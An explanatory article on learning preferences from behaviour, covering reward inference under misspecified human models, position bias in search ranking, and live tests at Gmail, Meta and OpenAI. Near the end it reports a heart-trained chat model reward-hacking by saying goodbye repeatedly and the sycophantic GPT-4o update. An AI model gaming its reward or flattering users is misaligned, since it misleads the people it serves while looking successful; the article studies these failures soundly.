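The size of c matters a great deal. For a single Bradley-Terry comparison, the bend equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring A, so it is small when p is near 0 or 1. Suppose the true gap between two scores is 1. The model then predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. If they actually do so 70% of the time, the fitted gap is 0.85. If the true gap is 5, the model predicts 99.3%, and an actual rate of 98% gives a fitted gap of 3.9. The error in the probability is smaller in the second case (1.3 percentage points instead of 3), but the error in the score gap is much larger (1.1 instead of 0.15).

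The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For people with mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the world, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a constant times the largest error in those beliefs. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%), the constant is 100,000.

The experiments were more reassuring. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either overestimated their control over their movements or cared too much about immediate rewards. The error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad.

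Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this human behaviour. The test is encouraging, but it covers only one game, one unknown number and one way of moving from a wrong model to the right one.

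The theorem also requires real behaviour to be log-concave, which a developer can't confirm by examining the model. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when this condition fails could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

Larger errors can make inference less accurate than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this in some cases when they simulated people with systematic biases, such as shortsightedness, and inferred their rewards with a model that assumes only random mistakes. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random mistakes. With the correct model, biased behaviour could reveal more about people's rewards than perfectly rational behaviour. For example, a rational driver might merge in the same way whatever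 speed they prefer, while a shortsighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake.

### Options the person never considered

A model of choice also needs a list of the options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

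The same mistake could occur in a chat log. Suppose a user compares a 500-word answer with a 700-word one and picks the shorter, but the log mistakenly lists the rejected alternatives as two answers of 100 and 200 words that the user never opened. A reward model trained on this record would learn that the user prefers long answers.

Freedman and colleagues simulated grid worlds where a robot learns from a route a person demonstrates but is wrong about which routes the person could choose. They measured regret, the reward lost because of this error. The worst results came when the person couldn't choose the best route and had options the robot didn't know about. The person might then pick the better of two poor routes, which could be the worst of all the routes the robot considered. The robot would conclude that the person preferred a long route through lava. Average regret in these cases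 was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. The average was 0.23 when the person still couldn't choose the best route but the robot's list included all the person's real options.

Most errors did no harm. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the high average came from a few cases with very high regret. Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and each list is equally likely to be the real one. If assuming list A when the person had list B does harm, the reverse mistake helps by the same amount.

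They suggest that robots should assume a long list of options, because this makes the worst cases less likely. That would not help with the peanut buyer, whose purchase is misleading because the robot's list includes a packet the buyer didn't notice. A robot can detect an error when someone chooses an option that isn't on its list, but here both packets are on the list, so neither choice would reveal the error. If other shoppers also notice only the flashy packet, their purchases will make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

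## Why did unbiased ranking methods bring so little on Baidu's search logs?

Search engines face the peanut buyer's problem on every page of results. A user who clicks the second result may have rejected the ninth or may never have scrolled down to it, and the click looks the same either way. Search researchers have a very large public log from the Chinese search engine Baidu, with expert ratings to check results against. Chat developers rarely have comparable data from a real product. On the Baidu log, methods with proofs of unbiasedness have done little better than methods that ignore the bias.

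### Examined and relevant

Most of these proofs assume the *position-based model*, in which a user clicks a result if and only if they examine its position and find the result relevant. If e(k) is the probability that users examine rank k, and R is the probability that they find the document relevant, then

P(click) = e(k) × R

This is a product like the copy rate f × g, but the probability of examination depends only on the rank, whereas g could differ for every response in a copy log.

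Suppose users always examine rank 1 but examine rank 5 only 20% of the time. A document that half of them find relevant gets a click from 50% of users at rank 1 and from 10% at rank 5. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) weights each click by 1/e(k), where e(k) is the probability that a user examines rank k, so a click at rank 5 counts as five. If R is the share of users who find the document relevant, the expected value of a weighted click is e(k) × R / e(k) = R at every rank. This is inverse propensity scoring with the examination probability as the propensity, so e(k) must be above zero wherever a relevant document appears and must depend only on things the log records.

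To estimate e(k), Joachims and colleagues propose a small experiment that swaps the top result with a lower one for some users. If a document gets clicks from 30% of users at rank 1 and from 6% at rank 5, then users examine rank 5 a fifth as often as rank 1. The document's relevance can't explain the drop, because the search engine chose at random who saw the swap. Only the ratios matter, since multiplying every e(k) by the same constant doesn't change the order of the documents.

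Swaps can also refute the position-based model, which implies that a move from rank 1 to rank 5 cuts every document's clicks by the same factor. Suppose users trust the search engine, so they click 80% of relevant results and 20% of irrelevant ones at rank 1, but only 32% and 2% at rank 5. The click rate of a document that 80% of users find relevant falls from 68% to 26%, a factor of 2.6. For a document that 10% find relevant, it falls from 26% to 5%, a factor of 5.2. With enough swaps, a developer would notice the difference.

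In simulations, the method's results matched the theorem. Joachims and colleagues counted documents that experts had rated highly as relevant and generated clicks from the position-based model with some random errors. As clicks accumulated, the weighted method approached the quality of a model trained on all the expert ratings, while the unweighted one hardly improved. Examination probabilities that were too high at low ranks did little harm to the weighted method, but probabilities that were too low could make it worse.

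The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, apart from the errors, and they judged relevance as the experts did. They also saw pages from a weak ranker trained on 1% of the ratings. A real search engine may differ in all these respects.

### Repeating Baidu's experiment

Baidu's dataset contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions, sampled at random from its traffic in April 2022. It also includes 397,572 expert ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, of documents for 7,008 queries. Zou and colleagues, who released the dataset, compared four bias corrections with a *naive* model trained on raw clicks, and none did significantly better overall.

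Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, repeated the comparison after finding several problems with the original. A random ordering of the test documents scored higher than any of the original models. The original IPS method took its examination probabilities from fixed values in a software library instead of estimating them for Baidu's users. More than a fifth of the documents were placeholders, either a box showing what other people had searched for or an entry with only a dash as its title. The comparison also mostly used *pointwise* training, which predicts the click on each result separately. *Listwise* training, which compares the results on a page with one another, often ranks better.

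Three competitions on the same data had produced much better scores, but they didn't show whether debiasing helped. The winners of one combined a position correction with a better language model and other improvements, and had no reason to test their system without the correction.

Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and estimated the examination probabilities from the log. They made three estimates by comparing clicks on the same document at different ranks, and a fourth by comparing documents with similar text. All four showed that users strongly favour the top ranks, so a lack of position bias can't explain the results.

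They then trained small ranking networks on about 1.8 million sessions, using three sets of input features. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, repeated every run five times, and stopped training according to how well the model predicted clicks. They used expert ratings only in the final evaluation, which covered 6,985 queries.

This was an offline test on production logs. Baidu's users never saw the new rankings, so the scores measure only how well the rankings match the experts' judgments.

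### Better click predictions without better rankings

The main score, DCG@10, adds up the expert ratings of the top ten documents, weighting higher ranks more heavily. Random order scores 6.69. BM25, a decades-old formula that matches words in the query with words in the document, scores 9.54.

The table gives the scores of the small networks. The *two-tower model* adds a document's score to a score for its position and converts the sum into a click probability. *RegressionEM* fills in missing labels with the same fractions as ImplicitRM, except that examination depends only on rank. The *dual learning algorithm* estimates relevance and examination together, using each to reweight clicks for the other. *LambdaRank*, a third type of training, concentrates on pairs of documents whose order affects the score.

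| Training | Baidu's language-model features | Hager and colleagues' language-model features | Word-matching features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, naive | 6.11 | 7.55 | 6.76 |
| Pointwise, two-tower | 6.11 | 7.64 | 6.70 |
| Pointwise, RegressionEM | 6.26 | 7.66 | 6.73 |
| Pointwise, IPS | 5.92 | 7.44 | 6.72 |
| Listwise, naive | 6.39 | 7.84 | 7.44 |
| Listwise, IPS | 6.36 | 7.89 | 7.52 |
| Listwise, dual learning | 6.38 | 7.89 | 7.51 |
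| LambdaRank, naive | 6.57 | 8.23 | 7.81 |
| LambdaRank, pairwise debiasing | 6.55 | 8.22 | 7.76 |

Within each type of training, the corrections changed the score by −0.20 to +0.15. Replacing pointwise training with LambdaRank, without any correction, raised it by 0.46 to 1.05.

Hager and colleagues also trained six language models from scratch, each on 512 million documents. The last column gives the average logarithmic penalty on click predictions (lower is better).

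| Training | DCG@10 | Click penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, naive | 7.25 | 0.227 |
| Pointwise, two-tower | 7.46 | 0.218 |
| Pointwise, IPS | 6.30 | 0.222 |
| Listwise, naive | 8.48 | – |
| Listwise, IPS | 7.45 | – |
| Listwise, dual learning | 7.80 | – |

The two-tower model gained 0.2 points, but IPS lost about a point with either type of training, and the best model used no correction. Training these models took a lot of computation, so Hager and colleagues used standard settings and report one result for each model. Some of the differences may therefore be due to chance or poor tuning. IPS may have been affected most, because it counts a click at a rarely examined rank as up to ten clicks, which can make training unstable.

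Every pointwise correction improved click predictions, both here and in the small networks, so the corrections had captured something true about how position affects clicks. But they didn't produce rankings that experts preferred. Morandi and Viswanathan's models of thumbs ratings had the same problem.

No click-trained model matched BM25. Even the networks that received the BM25 score as an input did worse than BM25 alone, so training on clicks moved them away from a ranking that the experts preferred.

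The doctoral thesis *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Hager, 2026) still reports, in a heading, that these methods yield "no or tiny improvements" on the Baidu data.

### Users who stop after one click

Zou and colleagues suspected that real users' behavior is more complicated than the position-based model allows. In that model, a user who examines five relevant results clicks all five. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that among Baidu sessions with any clicks, about two thirds have one click, a third have two, and only about 1.2% have more. Many users probably find what they need and leave, so the log contains many relevant documents that users examined but didn't click.

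A better set of weights can't always fix this. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, considers every method that turns each click and each non-click into a number, depending on how the search engine displayed the document, and then averages those numbers. Suppose that in a given display a click counts as a and a non-click as b. The expected average is

P(click) × a + (1 − P(click)) × b

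If the method is unbiased, this must equal R. Solving for the click probability gives

P(click) = (R − b) / (a − b)

For a document that always appears in the same display, the click probability must therefore be a straight-line function of its relevance, with a slope and intercept that may depend on the display but not on the document's relevance. If users behave in any other way, no choice of a and b works for every document.

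The position-based model passes this test because its line starts at zero and has slope e(k). The example of users who trust the search engine also passes. At rank 1, the click probability is 0.2 + 0.6R, so counting each click as 1.33 and each non-click as −0.33 gives an unbiased estimate of R.

In Oosterhuis's example of behaviour that fails, a user looks at the whole page and chooses one result, with probability proportional to its relevance. If the other documents' relevance adds up to 0.01, a document with relevance 0.01 gets half the clicks, and one with relevance 0.1 gets 91%. Ten times the relevance less than doubles the clicks, so the relationship is a curve. Baidu's users mostly click one or two results, so they may be closer to this case than to the position-based model.

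Methods that fit a model of clicks, such as the two-tower model, fall outside this theorem. Oosterhuis shows that they have a weaker guarantee, because they converge on the true relevance only if it can be identified from the clicks, and it is hard to know when it can. Oosterhuis also proves that pairwise debiasing, the last method in the first table, starts from assumptions that imply the clicks were already unbiased.

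Hager and colleagues doubt that complex user behaviour fully explains the small gains. In earlier studies, corrections based on the position-based model still helped when users behaved in more complex ways than it assumes, though less than corrections based on the correct model. But those users were simulated, so the objection depends on how closely the simulations match real behaviour.

Yu and colleagues improved on the naive model by changing the assumption. Their *DualIPW* multiplies the position-based model's two probabilities by a third, the probability that the user clicks anything on the page, and also weights clicks by the inverse of this third probability. On nDCG@10, which rescales DCG so that a perfect ranking scores 1, it reached 0.502, against 0.495 for the naive model and 0.493 for ordinary IPS. The gain over the naive model is statistically significant but only 1.5%.

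Yu and colleagues prove that DualIPW is unbiased if its propensities are correct. In practice, a small network estimates the new propensity from the ranks the user clicked, so for the two thirds of sessions with a single click, the combined weight depends only on that click's rank, as in ordinary IPS. For those sessions, the method has found a different set of position weights that experts prefer. They may prefer them because the explanation about satisfied users is right, but other explanations would lead to the same weights.

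The comparison also used 1,446 queries with expert ratings as a validation set, so expert opinion was available during development. The input features included the score of a strong language model from one of the competitions, which probably explains why even the naive model beat BM25's score of 0.477 here.

*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) departs further from the position-based model. It describes a user who weighs the effort of looking at another result against the chance of finding something better, and who learns about the quality of the page along the way. A very good result ends the search, and so can a very bad one, because it suggests the rest of the page is no better. A mediocre result keeps the user looking. Whether the user examines a result therefore depends on the relevance of earlier results, which the position-based model rules out.

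Ma trains a ranker on how far down the page each user looked instead of on clicks. On Baidu's logs, this ranker agreed with the experts more than click-trained models did when given the same features and sessions. This suggests that depth contains information about relevance that clicks miss. But Ma's method also relies on strong assumptions, including that users stop at the best possible moment, and a better score doesn't confirm them. Ma also points out that depth alone can't distinguish users who stopped because they were satisfied from those who gave up.

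### When could a log separate position from relevance?

Even if the position-based model is true, a log may not determine the relevance of each document, which was also the problem with the copy log. Suppose document A always appears at rank 1 and gets clicks from 30% of users, while document B always appears at rank 2 and gets clicks from 10%. A may be three times as relevant as B, or the two may be equally relevant and users may examine rank 2 a third as often as rank 1.

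*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition for recovering true relevance by fitting clicks. If we draw a line between two ranks whenever the same document appears at both for the same query, the lines must connect all the ranks, directly or through other ranks. A document that appears at ranks 1 and 2 determines how often users examine rank 1 relative to rank 2, and another that appears at ranks 2 and 3 extends the comparison to rank 3.

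Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove a similar result for two-tower models. If θ is the score for position and γ the score for relevance, the model sets

log-odds of a click = θ + γ

Adding 1 to θ at one rank and subtracting 1 from γ for every document there changes no prediction if those documents appear only at that rank. If a document also appears at another rank, θ must shift by the same amount there to keep the predictions unchanged, because the document has the same γ at both ranks. Once shared documents connect all the ranks, θ can only shift by the same amount at every rank, which doesn't affect the ranking.

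Most real systems compute γ from features of the document instead of estimating it separately for each one. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that similar documents at different ranks can then replace swaps. This requires the relevance score to change smoothly with the features, so that similar documents get similar scores. It works less well with many features, because few documents are then similar, and with deep networks, which can give similar documents very different scores. Smoothness is also an assumption about what users find relevant, and it cannot be checked directly from a single fixed ranking.

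Hager and colleagues think position bias is probably identifiable from Baidu's logs, because their four estimates of it agreed. The agreement is reassuring, but all four rely on the position-based model and could share an error. They acknowledge that documents probably changed rank for reasons the log doesn't record, rather than at random. If Baidu moves a page up when a news story makes it more relevant, some of its extra clicks at the top are due to the news, but all four estimates would attribute them to position.

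### Learning from a ranker that is already good

Correcting for position bias improves a ranking less when the production ranker is already strong. Suppose 60% of users find the top document relevant and 30% the second, and users always examine rank 1 but examine rank 2 only half the time. The click rates are then 60% and 15%. Weighting the clicks restores the second figure to 30% but doesn't change the order, which was already right.

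An error in the weights can now make the ranking worse. If the developer thinks users examine rank 2 only a fifth as often as rank 1, the second document's estimate becomes 75% and it moves ahead of the better one. The naive model exaggerates the gap between the documents but still puts them in the right order. Hager and colleagues noticed that the methods with the best scores on expert ratings also tended to agree with Baidu's original order, which fits this explanation.

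*Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zhang and Bendersky, 2023) identifies a related problem with the part of a two-tower model that learns about position. When a ranker puts relevant documents at the top, position becomes a sign of relevance, so the position score may absorb some of what the relevance score should learn. On Baidu's data, Yu and colleagues found that the paper's two remedies raised nDCG@10 from 0.495 to 0.497 with one and 0.496 with the other.

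Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke argue that the correlation alone does no harm, because a two-tower model takes both position and relevance into account. Their proof starts at the end of training, when the errors in predicted click probability, weighted by how often each document appears at each rank, must add up to zero for every document and for every rank. If the model can match every click probability exactly, all the errors are zero whatever the weights, so the production ranker has no effect on the result as long as the model is identified.

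If the model can't match the click probabilities, its errors depend on the weights. Suppose Baidu's ranker uses data on which websites users trust, but the researchers' model uses only the text. Two pages have the same text, but 60% of users find the trusted one relevant and 20% find the other relevant. Baidu always shows the trusted page at rank 1 and the other at rank 5, where users look half as often, so their click rates are 60% and 10%. The model has to treat the pages as equally relevant, so it estimates that users examine rank 5 a sixth as often as rank 1, instead of half as often. If Baidu had shown the pages in random order, both ranks would have had the same average relevance and the model would have estimated the right ratio.

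Simulations with a million sessions supported the theory. The model recovered the true position bias, even from the strongest ranker, when it could represent the simulated behaviour. The estimates were wrong if the model lacked 36 of the 136 features that the ranker used, or if it fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, and the error grew as the rankings became less random.

They also explain why earlier simulations made strong rankers look so harmful. Those studies created a strong ranker by sorting documents by their expert ratings. The features can't fully predict these ratings, so the simulated ranker used information that the model could never learn.

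In the simulations, weighting each record by one over the probability that the search engine shows that document at that rank removed much of the ranker's influence. It did not remove the error the model would have made even with random rankings. The weighting had no effect when each query always produced the same order, because there were no other orders to give more weight to.

Hidden features are a plausible problem for Baidu's data, since a commercial search engine surely uses more than the text and word-matching scores in these experiments. Developers can partly test for this problem. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke advise checking whether a model's errors in predicting clicks vary with how the production system places documents. Such a pattern would show that the model is wrong, but not which feature is missing.

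### What the expert ratings measure

Users saw the top ten results, whereas experts rated documents drawn from the top thousand candidates, probably including many that were far less relevant. Only 12.7% of the rated queries appear in the training data.

This helps explain why BM25 did so well. Matching words is a good way to reject off-topic documents, but a model learns little from clicks about rejecting them, because nearly every document in the top ten is on the right subject. Positivity also fails, because a document that Baidu never displayed had no chance of a click. But the naive model has the same problem, so the shift better explains why all the click-trained models scored low than why corrections added so little.

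Experts may also judge relevance differently from users. Someone who searches for the name of a phone may want to buy one, repair one or read reviews, and the expert has to guess which from the query. Joachims and colleagues see this as an advantage of clicks, because each user judges relevance to their own need. They suggest that experts try to estimate the average of those judgements. If experts misjudge that average, for instance by preferring a thorough article where most users want a shop, a method that estimated users' views perfectly would lose points when scored against the expert ratings.

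The ratings are experts' judgments of relevance, and they are free of position bias if the experts did not see Baidu's ranking. But researchers often treat them as the truth. For example, *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025), which tests another correction on the Baidu data, calls them "unbiased ground truth relevance labels".

A poor score on expert ratings could therefore mean that the position-based model or its examination probabilities are wrong, or that users and experts judge results differently. It doesn't refute the theorem, and Hager and colleagues write that their results challenge the validity of the methods only "in this scenario".

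We can't tell from the logs how much each explanation contributes. Disagreement between users and experts would account for the gap between click prediction and ranking quality, but it can't be the only problem if the production ranker also relied on features that the researchers lacked. Hager and colleagues ask for clicks on the same queries that experts rated, which would allow a direct comparison of clicks and ratings. Even then, researchers would have to correct the clicks for position before they could tell whether users and experts disagree.

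## How have models trained on user behaviour fared in live products?

Users' own behaviour decides the result of a live test, so the result doesn't depend on experts' judgements of relevance, which users may not share. A company that randomly gives some users a debiased ranker and others an ordinary one can learn whether debiasing brings more clicks. It can't learn whether the assumptions behind the proof are true, because a correction can help even when it is only roughly right. To test ignorability, researchers need a randomised experiment that measures what the corrected log was supposed to estimate.

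### Search for scientific articles

After their simulations, Joachims and colleagues ran a test on a live search engine for scientific articles. Its existing ranker used a formula with hand-set weights. The researchers ran their swap experiment for seven days to estimate the examination probabilities. They then used about 7,200 clicks from a 21-day log to train two rankers, one with inverse propensity weights and one without.

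The rankers were compared by *interleaving*, which merges two rankings into one page and counts which ranking's results get more clicks. Both rankings get a similar share of the top positions, so position bias should not favour either. The weighted ranker beat the hand-built one on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against the ranker trained on raw clicks, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Excluding ties, it won 61% of these queries, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 69%.

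This comparison is direct evidence that debiasing helped, because the two trained rankers differed only in their weights. The weighted ranker won even though its weights probably weren't the ones the theorem requires. The swaps gave noisy estimates, so the researchers smoothed them by mixing in the overall click rate at each rank. That rate falls with rank partly because lower results are less relevant, so the mixture probably understated how often users look at low ranks.

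### Gmail and Google Drive

Outside experts can't rate email search results, because only the user can read the messages. Bendersky, Wang and colleagues explain in *Learning with Sparse and Biased Feedback for Personal Search* that developers therefore often have to rely on clicks for both training and evaluation. A training set made of clicked queries is also skewed. If one query's right answer is at rank 1 and always gets a click, while another's is at rank 2 and gets a click half the time, the second query appears half as often as it should.

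*Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (2016) corrects for selection bias with weights that depend on the query. It reports significant improvements in online experiments on one of the world's largest personal search engines.

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, went beyond the position-based model by allowing for users who click a poor result because it is at the top. In their model, a user who examines a result at rank k clicks with probability h(k) if it is relevant and u(k) if it is not. With e(k) and R as in the position-based model,

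P(click) = e(k) × (h(k) × R + u(k) × (1 − R))

In logs from Gmail and Google Drive, the fitted model implied that users rarely skipped a relevant result they had examined, whatever its rank, but clicked irrelevant ones much more often near the top. The method therefore multiplies the usual weight, 1/e(k), by h(k)/(h(k) + u(k)), which is the probability that a clicked result was relevant if half of all results are relevant.

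Google tested the trust model on live Gmail searches for several weeks in August 2018, with about 100 million queries for each ranker. The baseline was ordinary IPS, with examination probabilities estimated from an experiment that swapped neighbouring results. Fully random ordering would be simpler, but Bendersky and colleagues report that it can reduce live performance by up to 30%. The trust model raised the click-through rate by 0.33%. If users clicked on half of all searches with the baseline, that would be one extra click in about 600 searches.

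The table shows the live results beside offline scores. Each offline column uses one set of weights for scoring and shows how far each ranker scored below the one trained with those weights.

| Weights used in training | Offline, scored without weights | Offline, scored with swap weights | Offline, scored with trust weights | Live click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.50% | −0.20% | No live test |
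| IPS, from swaps | −1.11% | 0 | −0.11% | Baseline |
| IPS, from ordinary clicks | −0.89% | −0.02% | −0.06% | +0.26% (±0.40) |
| Trust model | −0.48% | −0.11% | 0 | +0.33% (±0.28) |

In every column of offline results, the ranker trained with the same weights used for scoring did at least as well as any other, so offline scores can't show which weights are right. When scored offline with swap weights, the trust model looked slightly worse than the baseline, but it got more clicks from real users.

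The live test didn't include a ranker trained without correcting for position bias, so it can't show whether the correction beats ignoring the bias. The trust model and IPS from ordinary clicks differ by only 0.07 percentage points, far less than either margin of error. The test is therefore weak evidence that modelling trust in particular made the difference.

### A biased method that won

The method that won on Gmail is biased even if its model of users is true. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020), which discusses this method, proves that no IPS estimator can correct for trust bias. IPS weights only clicks, so an irrelevant document with some mistaken clicks always gets a positive score.

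The users in the earlier example, who trust the search engine, click 80% of relevant results and 20% of irrelevant ones at rank 1, and 32% and 2% at rank 5. If they always examine the result at rank 1 and examine the one at rank 5 40% of the time, a click counts as 0.8 at rank 1 and 2.35 at rank 5. A document that nobody finds relevant then scores 0.16 on average at rank 1 and 0.05 at rank 5, while one that everyone finds relevant averages 0.64 and 0.75. Only a document that half of users find relevant gets the same average score, 0.40, at both ranks.

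The model also has an identification problem like the copy log's, because its click probabilities depend only on the products e(k) × h(k) and e(k) × u(k). The click rates at rank 5 would be the same if users examined that rank 80% of the time and clicked half as readily, but the weight would then be 1.18 instead of 2.35. Even unlimited clicks would not show which weight is right. Agarwal and colleagues note that their higher estimates of examination at low ranks agree with an eye-tracking study, which is useful support from outside the log.

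A company that wants more clicks can reasonably use the method despite these problems. The gain in live use shows that the weights were useful on Gmail, but it is only weak evidence that users behave as the model assumes.

*Attribute-based Propensity for Unbiased Learning in Recommender Systems* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar approach to three recommenders in Google Drive. It lets the probability that a user examines an item depend on the item's position, whether the user is on a phone or a computer, and whether the user opened a file through the recommendations or in some other way. The paper reports significant improvements over the production systems in offline and live tests, and Google deployed the new models. In all three systems, weighted offline scores predicted live performance better than unweighted ones.

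### Wrong assumptions or noisy weights?

A correction can fail because its assumptions are wrong or because its weights make training unstable. Collecting more data helps only with the instability. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the weighted ranker did better than the naive one when there were enough clicks, but worse when clicks were scarce, because a few clicks with large weights had too much influence. Capping the largest weights helped on small samples, though it introduced some bias.

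The two explanations are harder to separate on Gmail. Agarwal and colleagues divided the swap data into ten parts and found that the estimated examination probabilities hardly varied between them, so random error in those probabilities can't explain why ordinary IPS did worse than the trust model. They conclude that the position-based model is less accurate. But the trust model's weights are also much smaller at low ranks, which they say probably made training more stable. A live test of ordinary IPS with capped weights would have helped to show how much of the gain came from stability.

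Sometimes there is little bias to remove. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) trained rankers on about four million queries each from an email service and a file storage service. Correcting with swap weights improved the offline score by 2.14% for email but only 0.15% for file storage. The researchers treat the 0.15% as roughly the most any correction could have gained on file storage. Weights estimated from ordinary clicks changed the score by +1.95% for email and −0.07% for file storage. The samples were about the same size, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the poor result on file storage.

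Baidu's logs may combine several of these problems, since the production ranker was already strong and the largest IPS weights were about ten.

### Advertising experiments at Meta

The live tests above compare rankers, but they don't check whether the recorded features account for everything that matters. Advertising research checks this more directly. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested estimates from ordinary logs with rich user data against hundreds of randomised experiments at Meta. The estimates often differed greatly from the experimental results.

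The experiments withhold an ad from a random group of the people eligible to see it. Suppose 2% of people who see an ad for running shoes buy a pair, compared with 1% of people who don't see it but have the same recorded features. From the log, the ad appears to have doubled sales. But if 1.8% of the randomly chosen group buy a pair, the ad raised sales by only about 11%. Most of the apparent effect came from showing the ad to people who were already more likely to buy.

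The hidden confounder here could be a plan to start running. A gap between the log and the experiment means the adjustment failed, but the cause is not always a hidden confounder. A poorly fitted model of the recorded features could cause a similar error.

*Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) explains that most firms measure their ads with observational data. They hope that, once they adjust for enough characteristics, people who saw an ad will resemble people who didn't. The paper quotes an earlier study by Gordon and colleagues, which concluded that "even good data prove inadequate to yield reliable estimates of advertising effects".

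These results are a warning for preference learning, because Meta's user data are much richer than a typical chat log. But they don't show how large the errors in preference learning would be. Advertising systems create strong confounding by targeting people who are likely to respond, whereas chat users decide for themselves whether to press a thumb button. Advertisers can also see whether people who weren't shown an ad bought the product, while chat developers can't see whether users who gave no feedback were satisfied.

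### Training on heart emojis

Han and colleagues at Meta tested the effect of training a chat assistant on its users' reactions. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using their reward model for hearts and others for helpfulness and safety. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

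| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because Meta assigned users at random, the 28% rise is good evidence that the training caused more hearts. The 9.7% rise is less certain. Han and colleagues calculated its p-value, 0.034, as if every prompt were independent, but they randomised by user, and one user can write many prompts and leave many hearts. Allowing for this would widen the confidence interval, perhaps enough to include zero.

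The increase in goodbyes is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The goodbye is a sign that the conversation went well, but saying it earlier doesn't make the conversation better. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

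The reward model for hearts had looked reliable before this training. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. But nobody had trained those models directly to earn hearts. A model trained on the score can raise it by using patterns that used to accompany hearts, such as goodbyes.

The live test measured the same behaviour that the reward model predicted, so its results don't show how satisfied users were. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who left more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. That correlation may exist because people who like the assistant both leave more hearts and return. Han and colleagues leave training on retention to future work.

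### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the problem. But it didn't publish a comparison with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

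OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release. Their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the results from users.

Correcting for missing ratings might not have prevented this. Even if every user had rated every answer honestly, someone who asked whether to quit a job might still have given a thumbs up to enthusiastic encouragement and regretted following it a month later. The ratings would accurately record what people thought when they read the answers, which is the wrong target if the developer cares about how the advice turned out. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to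 long-term satisfaction.

Selective feedback may also have played a part. If flattered users are more willing to leave a thumbs up, the share of positive ratings rises faster than satisfaction does. OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish this effect from users sincerely liking the flattery.

The Meta and OpenAI cases show that a system can do well on a behavioural signal while getting worse in ways the signal doesn't measure. They don't refute any proof of unbiasedness, because neither company claimed to have an unbiased estimate of satisfaction.

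### Which tests reach the public

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products, and they have little reason to publish tests in which a new method made no difference. Outside researchers usually need a company's permission to see such data. The academics Gordon and Zettelmeyer became Facebook employees for three hours a week to get access, and Moakler works for Meta and owns its stock.

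Selective publication can make a useless method look effective. Suppose 40 companies test a correction that does nothing. On average, one will find a statistically significant gain by chance. If only that company publishes, readers will see only the successful test. The Gmail result is vulnerable to this because its lower limit is a gain of only 0.05%. Joachims and colleagues' comparison with the naive ranker has a p-value of 0.006, so there would have to be many more unpublished attempts for chance to explain it.

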